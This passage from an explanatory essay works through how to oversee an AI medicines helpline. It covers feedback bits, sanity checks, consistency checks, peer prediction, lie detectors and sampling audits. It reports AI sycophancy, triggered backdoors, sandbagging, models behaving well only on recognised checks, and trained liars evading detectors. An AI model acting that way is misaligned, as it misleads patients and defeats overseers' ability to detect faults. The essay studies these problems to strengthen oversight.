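Picking answers at random means the pharmacist spends most of the day approving good ones. Christiano also suggested active learning, which sends people the cases whose labels are likely to be most informative. For yes-no verdicts, those are the answers with about an even chance of being wrong.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, show that several measures of the training signal all peak at 50 per cent. One is the chance that a group of N answers to the same question contains both successes and failures. If each answer succeeds with probability p, that chance is

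$$S_N(p) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

When all the answers in a group get the same reward, subtracting the average leaves every advantage at zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight answers and a success rate of 95 per cent, this happens about two times in three. The pharmacist could judge 12 groups like this in a day, and only about four would affect the model. At a success rate of 50 per cent, nearly all of them would.

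Zhu and colleagues tried to bring success rates closer to 50 per cent for models learning to fix software bugs. When a model failed most of its eight attempts at a problem, they restarted it partway through a successful attempt. When it mostly succeeded, they restarted it partway through a failed attempt, so it had to recover. A model with 14 billion parameters reached ordinary training's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and a larger model did so in 173 hours instead of 268.

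In a separate test on mathematics, ordinary training took 211 steps. Helping only with the hard problems reduced this to 186, and also making the easy ones harder reduced it to 110. This is relevant to a helpline that is usually right, because most verdicts on its answers are wasted on easy questions. But the rewards in these experiments came from automatic checks, which are cheap and not subject to fatigue, and the scores are averages over repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs.

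At the helpline, the developers could send the pharmacist the answers that the evaluator is least sure about. If half of these are wrong and the pharmacist still errs 10 per cent of the time, each verdict carries 0.53 bits, more than four times as much as a verdict on a random answer. But answers that are hard for the evaluator may also be hard for the pharmacist. If the pharmacist's error rate on them is 30 per cent, each verdict carries only 0.12 bits, no more than a verdict on a random answer.

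Selection also misses the errors that the evaluator makes with confidence. If the evaluator has learned to rate a dangerous answer as fine, it will never send that answer to the pharmacist, so some of the hundred verdicts should still go to answers chosen at random. Developers also need randomly chosen answers to estimate how often the system is wrong.

### Yes-no verdicts against richer feedback

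Written corrections carry far more information than clicks, but it is unclear how much of this advantage remains when tired people write them and a model learns from them. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, a study at the University of Florida and two other universities.

Participants watched up to 100 short video clips in 30 minutes and checked a description of each. Half of the descriptions were correct. One group clicked yes or no, another marked the wrong words, a third replaced them, and a fourth could rewrite the description freely. The researchers excluded 13 people for low scores and analyzed the remaining 136.

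The yes-no group was by far the fastest. Free text scored highest for quality overall, but in the last quarter of the session its score fell sharply, below the scores for marking words and replacing words. People also wrote faster in that quarter, which suggests that they had begun to put in less effort. The quality scores are not quite comparable, since a yes or no could earn only 0 or 1, while free text earned credit for each part of the description and could score above 1 for added details.

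The researchers then trained two models that process video to judge whether a description was accurate, using each type of feedback.

| Feedback | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Yes-no feedback produced most of the improvement for the least effort. Marking which words were wrong was no better, even though it conveys more information. These results are weak evidence about training, though. Only ten clips were set aside for testing, and the prompts included the person's feedback, so a model could do well by repeating the person's "no" without learning much about videos.

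Shahriari and colleagues also had a language model turn the briefer feedback into full sentences. When people had supplied the right words, this raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68 to 82 per cent. When they had only clicked yes or no, the language model had to invent the correction, and accuracy fell from 65 to 26 per cent.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI researcher John Schulman and colleagues at that company, makes a similar point mathematically. In a policy-gradient update, the sum over tokens depends only on the answer the model wrote. The overseer's standards affect the update only through the advantage A. Everything the update can reveal about those standards has to pass through that one number, so

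$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A),$$

where G is the update, R is the unknown rule by which the overseer rewards answers, and the history is everything the model has already been through. If A can take only a few values, each answer provides at most a few bits, however long the answer is and however large the model.

In one of their experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, the training supplied at most 320,000 bits. The researchers therefore expected that a small add-on to the model could hold everything the model learned, and an add-on with about 3 million parameters performed as well as retraining all 8 billion. This result is consistent with the one-bit estimate but doesn't prove it, since a small add-on might be enough for other reasons. They note that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, because other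 kinds of reinforcement learning can learn from what happens during an attempt.

The helpline pharmacist would need nearly nine years to give 320,000 yes-no verdicts, each supplying at most one bit of information. Thinking Machines puts the information in typical training text at around 1 bit per token, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about 3. At those rates, a 150-word example answer, which is about 200 tokens long, would supply 200 to 600 bits.

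Yet reinforcement learning works much better than these figures suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, points out that language models can improve a lot in as few as ten training steps. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, it notes, although imitation provides a signal on every token. The essay's explanation is that most of the bits in text concern things like the choice of the next word, which hardly affect whether the task succeeds, while the very few bits in a reward are all about success.

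On this account, reinforcement learning can quickly improve a model that already succeeds some of the time, but can't teach it something that takes many bits to specify, such as a language. The same should be true of the helpline. If the answerer sometimes mentions the risk of combining warfarin with ibuprofen and sometimes forgets, a few verdicts may be enough to make it reliable. If it has never encountered a newly discovered interaction, every answer it gives about that interaction will be wrong, and it can't learn what the interaction is from a hundred noes, though it could from a single written correction.

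As the essay acknowledges, the explanation also assumes that the reward measures the right thing. A reward that consistently measures something slightly different, such as whether people liked the answer, will train the model toward that instead.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

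OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI reasoned that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

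The clicks were only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

The checks before release didn't stop the update. Results on OpenAI's standard tests were generally good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

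OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI had plenty of verdicts. More clicks would have reduced the effect of random mistakes, but not the effect of a preference for agreement that many users share. The user trial had the same weakness, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

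A medicines helpline that made the same change could get thousands of verdicts a day from its patients, compared with 100 from its pharmacist. Patients can easily tell whether a reply was rude or confusing, but one who hoped to take ibuprofen for a bad back may well click thumbs-down on a reply that warns her not to.

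## Sanity-check questions

After an update, the helpline's developers need to find out quickly whether the answerer has a new fault. A hundred verdicts a day may take weeks to reveal one, but questions with known answers are faster. They can serve as the thousand sanity-check questions that Saunders suggested adding to the lookup table. A pharmacist at the helpline would write questions such as "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and their correct answers, and a program would ask the answerer each question and compare its reply with the pharmacist's. At five minutes each, a thousand questions take about 83 hours to write. The program can then run them as often as the developers like without using more of the pharmacist's time.

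### How many checks a fault can survive

Suppose the update has introduced a fault that makes 2 per cent of answers wrong. If each check question independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that the fault escapes n of them is

$$(1-0.02)^n.$$

A fault that affects 2 per cent of answers has a 13 per cent chance of going undetected in 100 checks, and about a two-in-a-billion chance in 1,000. A rarer fault that affects one answer in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of going undetected in 1,000 checks. If the system answers about 10,000 patients a day, that fault gives about ten of them a wrong answer each day.

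The checks also have to be different questions, not rewordings of the same ones. If the thousand checks are a hundred questions in ten wordings each, and the fault affects either every wording of a question or none, the fault goes undetected 13 per cent of the time, the same as with only a hundred checks.

Sanity-check questions can miss some faults entirely. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage by AI models, describes models from a collection called Liars' Bench. Researchers trained them to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt began with a trigger, such as a man's first name, an afternoon or evening time, or a formal greeting. If the helpline's answerer gave wrong answers only after a formal greeting, and none of the pharmacist's check questions began with one, a million such questions would miss the fault just as a thousand would.

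Suppose the developers think there is a 90 per cent chance that their questions cover whatever fault the update has introduced. A fault that shows on 2 per cent of checks when covered then escapes with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.98^n.$$

This comes to 22 per cent for 100 checks and 10 per cent for 1,000, and it stays at 10 per cent however many more the developers add. They would do better to widen the coverage, for example by copying the openings of real messages onto the check questions. If one message in fifty opens with a formal greeting, so will about one check in fifty, and the checks can then catch the hidden fault as easily as an ordinary 2 per cent fault. The developers don't need to guess the trigger, as long as patients use it.

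### What a failed check shows

When the answerer fails a check, either its reply or the pharmacist's stored reply is wrong. To judge whether there is a wider fault, the developers have to compare how likely the result would be with the fault and without it. That comparison is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no fault})}.$$

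Suppose one update in ten introduces the 2 per cent fault, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9 before any check. Suppose also that a sound system fails one check in 1,000, perhaps because the program misjudges a correct reply. A single failed check then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.001, or 20, which raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of 69 per cent. This figure is correct only if the developers ran a single check.

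| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | | 10% |
| 1 check, failed | 20 | 69% |
| 100 checks, none failed | 0.15 | 1.6% |
| 100 checks, one failed | 3.0 | 25% |
| 100 checks, two failed | 61 | 87% |

In a thousand checks, a sound system would fail one on average, and a faulty system would fail about twenty. A single failure is therefore strong evidence that the system doesn't have this particular fault, although somebody should still correct the wrong answer.

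### Checks that the system recognises or has learned

These figures hold only if the answerer treats a check like any other question. A faulty system might recognize the checks if, for example, a thousand tidy questions arrive together at three in the morning, unlike patients' messages. If it behaves well only on the checks, it passes as often as a sound system. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a perfect score gives the developers no evidence about whether the system is sound.

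Training a system on its check questions can make them less useful, even if the system never recognises them as checks. If it memorises the answers to 900 of 1,000 check questions, only the other 100 can still reveal a fault, and a fault that affects 2 per cent of answers will go undetected 13 per cent of the time.

The obvious remedies are to keep the check questions out of training, vary them, replace them with new ones, and mix them unannounced into the patients' questions. However, replacing all thousand every month would take about half of a pharmacist's working time.

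Unannounced questions also don't help against a fault if they don't contain its trigger. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Models trained to underperform only under certain conditions could evade every method that looked only at what they wrote, and their written reasoning didn't necessarily reveal the sandbagging.

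### Answers that have to agree

A consistency check needs no stored reply, so a program can write one for every question that patients send in. It asks related questions and tests whether the answers fit together. If the answerer says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, it can't also say that the combination is dangerous. If it says that naproxen stays in the body longer than ibuprofen, and piroxicam longer than naproxen, it can't say that ibuprofen outlasts piroxicam. The chance that a tablet causes drowsiness and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100 per cent. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer either. (Paraphrases can also expose an ambiguous question, but here the question is clear and the disagreement exposes a wrong answer.)

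Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalize this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If several questions are related in a way that people can verify, their correct answers must be related in a corresponding way. When the system's answers aren't, at least one is wrong. The check doesn't show which, but the pharmacist can now use verdicts on pairs of answers that certainly contain a mistake.

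Chess is a good test of the idea because engines play far better than people, yet any amateur can see that rotating a board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and no castling. Fluri and colleagues gave the engine Leela Chess Zero 200,000 random positions of this kind and compared its evaluations after rotating and mirroring each board. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2 per cent of positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions. In another test, the engine gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning a position from a master-level game, then 0 per cent after Black played the move the engine recommended.

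Letting the engine search eight times as many positions cut the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions to make the inconsistency worse, found up to nine times as many severe failures as testing random positions did, though fewer mild ones. This supports choosing checks adversarially when serious faults are rare.

The same researchers tested two OpenAI language models' forecasts on 380 questions about future events. The table shows the share of strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

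| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity | A forecast world record never gets worse in a later year | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
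| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both nearly eliminated its failures on negation but didn't help with the other two checks. It failed five more sets of questions on each of those, which may be due to chance. Developers who train a system to pass one check therefore can't assume that it has become more consistent in general.

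Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance to an event and also to its opposite. A bet against each costs 40p and pays £1 if it wins. One of them must win, so the bettor spends 80p and is sure of a 20p profit. The researchers' score is the guaranteed profit against a market with a logarithmic pricing rule. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the score is

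$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

It is zero when p and q add up to 1. For forecasts of 50 and 60 per cent it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58 per cent of negation checks and 56 per cent of paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites. Given how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, current models probably pass more of these simple checks.

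A failed check is most useful if inconsistent systems also tend to be inaccurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions with known outcomes by comparing each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. On two sets of questions, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for a check on conditional probabilities, but 0.60 and −0.36 for a check on negation. They tested only a few forecasters, and part of the relationship arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

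The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusts its own answers to remove inconsistencies. It improved on the checks it had adjusted for, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate overall. A forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50 per cent to every question. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, drawing checks at random from a wide range or having an adversary write checks that the system is likely to fail.

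An answerer can also be consistently wrong. Suppose it gets 10 per cent of yes-no questions wrong. If its errors are independent, it will give different answers to two wordings of the same question 18 per cent of the time, and both answers will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. But if the errors come from fixed misconceptions, both answers will be wrong 10 per cent of the time and they will never disagree. For example, an answerer that has wrongly learned that grapefruit is harmless with every statin will make that mistake however a patient words the question.

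### Comparing answers with those of other systems

Another system may not share the misconception. Voting among several systems works for yes-no questions, but two written answers rarely match word for word. Peer prediction instead scores an answer by how much it helps predict what other systems wrote. Economists developed this method for surveys and similar settings, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

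A small language model acts as the predictor. It estimates the probability of another system's answer, first without help and then after reading the answer under test. If A<sub>s</sub> is the answer under test and A<sub>t</sub> is the other system's, the score is

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t),$$

added up over all the other systems. Suppose the predictor gives another system's answer about warfarin a probability of 10 per cent, and this rises to 40 per cent once it has read the answer under test. With logarithms to base 2, the answer earns 2 bits. If a misleading answer lowers the probability to 5 per cent, it loses 1 bit. (The probability of any particular long answer is really minute, but only the ratio matters.)

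Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when all the systems start from the same beliefs about how their answers are related. If the others are honest, no system can expect to gain by deceiving, and none would be better off in any other equilibrium. With different starting beliefs, the result holds approximately if the group is large and varied enough. The proof does not cover systems that collude.

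The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 fields. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Then, without using any correct answers, they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

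The predictor's weakness was useful. Direct judging was worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times. The researchers explain that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more. A stronger predictor can do badly. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and whether an answer was correct was 0.19 for a predictor with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion.

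The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across fields of mathematics, 0.82 in biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method worked better on questions that require reasoning than on those that require knowledge, so it might suit a dosage calculation better than a question about a little-known side effect.

The method can fail when most of the systems are deceptive. With four systems and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive systems scored higher than the honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. A much smaller predictor did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four systems were deceptive. Honest mistakes cause a similar problem, because the theory rewards systems for reporting what they believe. If every system has learned the same outdated dose, each wrong answer helps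 to predict the others and scores well.

### Unrelated questions after a suspect answer

Giving a false answer despite having the correct information might affect what a system says next. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a lie detector on this idea. They counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt.

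The researchers' program followed each suspect answer with 48 unrelated yes-no questions. Of these, 24 were about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), 10 were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 were ambiguous or meaningless. The program reset the conversation after each question so that one reply couldn't influence the next. A simple statistical model then turned the 48 replies into a probability that the original answer was a lie. The researchers trained and tested this model on 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers from GPT-3.5. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether it had just lied was useless, because it never admitted to it.

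AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. On new topics, the detector's AUC was above 0.99. The detector also worked on most of the models that the researchers had trained to lie, including models that were not in its training data. When a model lied to achieve a goal, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, the AUC was 0.76. When a model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the model's actual replies raised the 0.42 to 0.74.

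A system might recognise that it is being tested. Meaningless questions seemed a promising way around this, because even a clever liar can't tell which answer to them would look honest. With probabilities, a detector that used only these questions had an AUC of 0.81 on the goal-directed lies, though the researchers could not explain why the questions worked.

Later results were much worse. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the test at the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 unrelated questions. They also trained 13 models to hide something and lie about it. One kind, for example, assumed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's sex. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

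Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. When prompts had told a model to lie, the unrelated questions achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.85. On the trained models they achieved 0.50, no better than chance, and the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.62. The questions also did poorly when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the secret about the user's sex, so training doesn't fully explain the drop. The models that Pacchiardi and colleagues had trained lied about everything, but a model that lies about only one secret may answer unrelated questions normally.

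A balanced accuracy of 0.50 means that the detector flags lies and honest answers at the same rate, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Even a balanced accuracy of 0.85 would be of limited use at the helpline. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 answers were lies, and the detector correctly classified 85 per cent of the lies and 85 per cent of the honest answers. It would flag 85 lies and 1,485 honest answers, and the pharmacist could check only 100 of these 1,570 answers.

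Other detectors did better. One read a model's internal activity while it answered "did you lie?" and scored 0.65 on the trained models. A language model that read their written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any model to evade the detectors, which would be a harder test.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity can also be unreliable. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier ones on examples where telling the truth meant, for instance, breaking a formatting instruction. Every detector failed at least one of three such tests because it was partly tracking something that usually goes along with truth. Their new detector passed all three. Adding a follow-up question doesn't reliably help. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight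 in Preference Learning* (2026) added an exchange in which the model confirmed that it had answered truthfully. Accuracy hardly changed on familiar data, and on other data it rose for some Llama models and fell for Qwen models.

Most wrong answers at a helpline are probably honest mistakes, which a lie detector isn't meant to catch. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, their detector still gave a low probability of lying.

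### Testing whether the answer informed the patient

An AI's answer can be correct and still mislead the person who receives it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed checking for this by questioning the person. One AI system, the explainer, tells a person about a subject. Another, the examiner, then asks the person a single yes-no question about it, and both systems earn a reward if the person answers correctly.

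The examiner starts from a randomly drawn technical question, such as what would happen if a certain event occurred, and has to put it into words the person can understand. The explainer doesn't know which question will come up, so its best strategy is to give the person a good general understanding. If the list of questions were fixed, the explainer could just coach the person on the answers.

Armstrong doesn't let the examiner question the person freely, because the examiner might then piece together the explainer's message from things the person heard but didn't understand. He also suggests running the full procedure only about one time in a thousand, since the explainer can't predict which explanations will lead to a test. The design assumes that neither system can manipulate the person, and he proposes it without running an experiment.

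After a patient reads that she shouldn't take ibuprofen with warfarin, the helpline might ask her, "If you have a headache tomorrow, can you take one ibuprofen tablet?" If she replies yes, the answer failed, even if the pharmacist would have approved every sentence. Her reply takes none of the pharmacist's time, but a correct reply is weak evidence that she understood. Suppose a patient who understood the answer replies correctly 95 per cent of the time, and one who didn't guesses and is right half the time. A wrong reply is then ten times as likely from a patient who didn't understand, while a right one is only 1.9 times as likely from a patient who did.

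Testing one patient in a thousand gives ten replies a day. That is too few to judge a day's answers, but the thousand replies collected over 100 days would be enough to estimate the share of correct ones to within about three percentage points. Someone also has to know the correct reply to each question. They can look it up in a reference work for ibuprofen and warfarin. For a rare combination of drugs, the AI's answer and the stored reply might rely on the same outdated source, and a patient who understood the wrong advice would then pass the check.

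## Checking a small sample of answers

The pharmacist can look up an answer properly before judging it, instead of relying on stored replies or patients' understanding. But the pharmacist has time to do this for only 100 of the day's 10,000 answers.

### The chance of finding an error

The reasoning is the same as for check questions. If a share r of the answers are wrong, n answers picked at random are all right with probability (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong answer is

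$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong, or ten a day. A day's 100 checks have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one wrong answer. A week's 700 checks have about an even chance, and 3,000 checks, which take 30 days, have a 95 per cent chance. By then about 300 wrong answers have gone out to patients.

The chance of finding a wrong answer depends far more on the number of checks than on the share of answers they cover. If the helpline grew to a million answers a day with the same error rate, 3,000 random checks would still have a 95 per cent chance of including a wrong one, but patients would receive 30,000 wrong answers in those 30 days.

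Now suppose the pharmacist makes n checks and finds nothing wrong. The usual way to put an upper limit on the error rate is to find the rate at which a clean run that long would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 checks with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 300 wrong answers a day. After 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1 per cent, or ten a day. Checks made before an update are weak evidence about the updated system, so developers who update it every month have to restart the count at about 3,000.

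### Mistakes in the checks

These figures assume that the pharmacist recognises every wrong answer. If the pharmacist marks 30 per cent of wrong answers as right, the probability of finding an error in each check is 0.7r instead of r. The chance of finding at least one error in 3,000 checks then falls from 95 to 88 per cent, and raising it back to 95 per cent takes about 4,300 checks.

Experts can miss many of the errors in the answers they check. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught only 44 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in its output. They caught 55 per cent of the largest errors and 29 per cent of the smallest.

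| Share of wrong answers that the overseer misses | Chance that 3,000 checks find an error, if one answer in 1,000 is wrong | Upper limit on the error rate after 3,000 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.10% |
| 30% | 88% | 0.14% |
| 56%, as in *EduPanel* | 73% | 0.23% |

The same experts objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs. In 3,000 random checks at the helpline, a pharmacist with the same error rates would reject one or two wrong answers and about 300 right ones, so the rejected answers would need a second opinion.

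False alarms also distort estimates of the error rate. If the pharmacist rejects a share s of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, the share of all answers rejected is x = rs + (1 − r)f. Solving for r gives

$$r = \frac{x-f}{s-f}.$$

If s is 70 per cent, f is 1 per cent and one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the pharmacist rejects about 1.07 per cent of answers, and nearly all of those rejections are false alarms. If the developers think f is 0.9 per cent, they will estimate an error rate of 0.24 per cent, more than twice the true rate of 0.1 per cent.

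### Missing faults because they are rare

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiment on this effect in visual search, people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of images contained a target, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

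Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a separate session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work, where cancer is rare, than in the later session, where half of the scans showed it.

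*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not measurably change. The effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming there was nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

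It is unclear how far this applies to pharmacists reading medical advice, because they seldom learn whether their verdicts were right. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, participants began to put borderline cases in it. A pharmacist who did the same would reject too many answers instead of too few.

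Adding more overseers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones. Majority votes missed even more, because a voter was more likely than not to get a cancerous cell wrong.

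The same researchers then tested remedies on 290 users of a medical labelling platform. A fifth of the unlabelled pictures showed cancerous cells, and the platform mixed in pictures with known answers and gave feedback on those. When half of the known pictures showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When a fifth of the known pictures showed cancerous cells, the combined yes-no judgments of nine people missed 28 per cent of the cancerous cells. Combined probabilities, statistically corrected because people tend to set them too low, missed about 9 per cent and raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of normal cells.

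The helpline could similarly mix known wrong answers into the ones the pharmacist checks. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets with feedback helped people find more of the real ones, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. However, people mainly improved at finding targets that resembled the planted ones. Planting wrong answers about warfarin might therefore do little to help the pharmacist notice a wrong dose of insulin. Other ways to help people notice rare targets have mostly failed, including making them wait before they respond and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at.

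AI reviewers can have a related weakness. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model check briefs that another had drafted from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, but in none when it was told the true rate. The experiment used only one reviewing model, so others may behave differently.

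### Choosing which answers to check

A sample with more errors gives the pharmacist more to find and may also make errors harder to miss. But it no longer represents all the answers that patients receive.

| How the helpline chooses answers | What the checks estimate | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| At random | The error rate across all answers | They seldom include a rare or serious error |
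| A fixed number from each topic | The error rate in each topic | A plain average gives small topics too much weight |
| Lowest stated confidence first | The error rate among answers the system is unsure of | They overstate the overall rate if unsure answers are worse, and miss confident errors |
| Greatest potential harm first | The error rate where mistakes are most dangerous | They overstate or understate the overall rate, depending on whether dangerous questions are harder |

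Suppose the answerer is unsure of 1,000 of the day's answers, and six of the ten wrong answers are among them. If the pharmacist checks only unsure answers, 3,000 checks will include about 18 wrong ones, compared with three in a random sample. The sample's error rate will be 0.6 per cent, six times the overall rate. The pharmacist will never see the four wrong answers that the answerer gives confidently each day.

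A mixed sample avoids the bias if the developers record how likely each answer was to be checked. Let π<sub>i</sub> be that probability for answer i, and count each wrong answer found as 1/π<sub>i</sub> wrong answers. With N answers altogether, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{found wrong}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose the pharmacist checks 80 of the 1,000 unsure answers each day and 20 of the 9,000 confident ones. Each error found in an unsure answer then counts as 12.5 errors, and each one found in a confident answer counts as 450. On average, this weighting gives the right overall error rate. In 30 days the pharmacist finds about 15 errors, compared with three in a random sample. But the estimate is less precise, with a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.06, because it depends heavily on whether the pharmacist happens to check one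 of the few confident answers that are wrong. Weighting cannot correct a sample if some answers had no chance of being checked.

Checks can also be more effective when they include unflagged answers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary reviews of other cases raised that to 25. When the AI flagged every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions met their target with flagged cases alone and 27 with both kinds of review.

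Stated confidence is useful for choosing checks only if it reflects accuracy, while potential harm matters even when the answerer is usually right. Lijo's model of checking makes the trade-off explicit. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is present, R the time to repair it, and c the cost of letting it through, also in minutes. If errors turn up at a steady rate during checking, an answer is worth checking when its chance of being wrong exceeds

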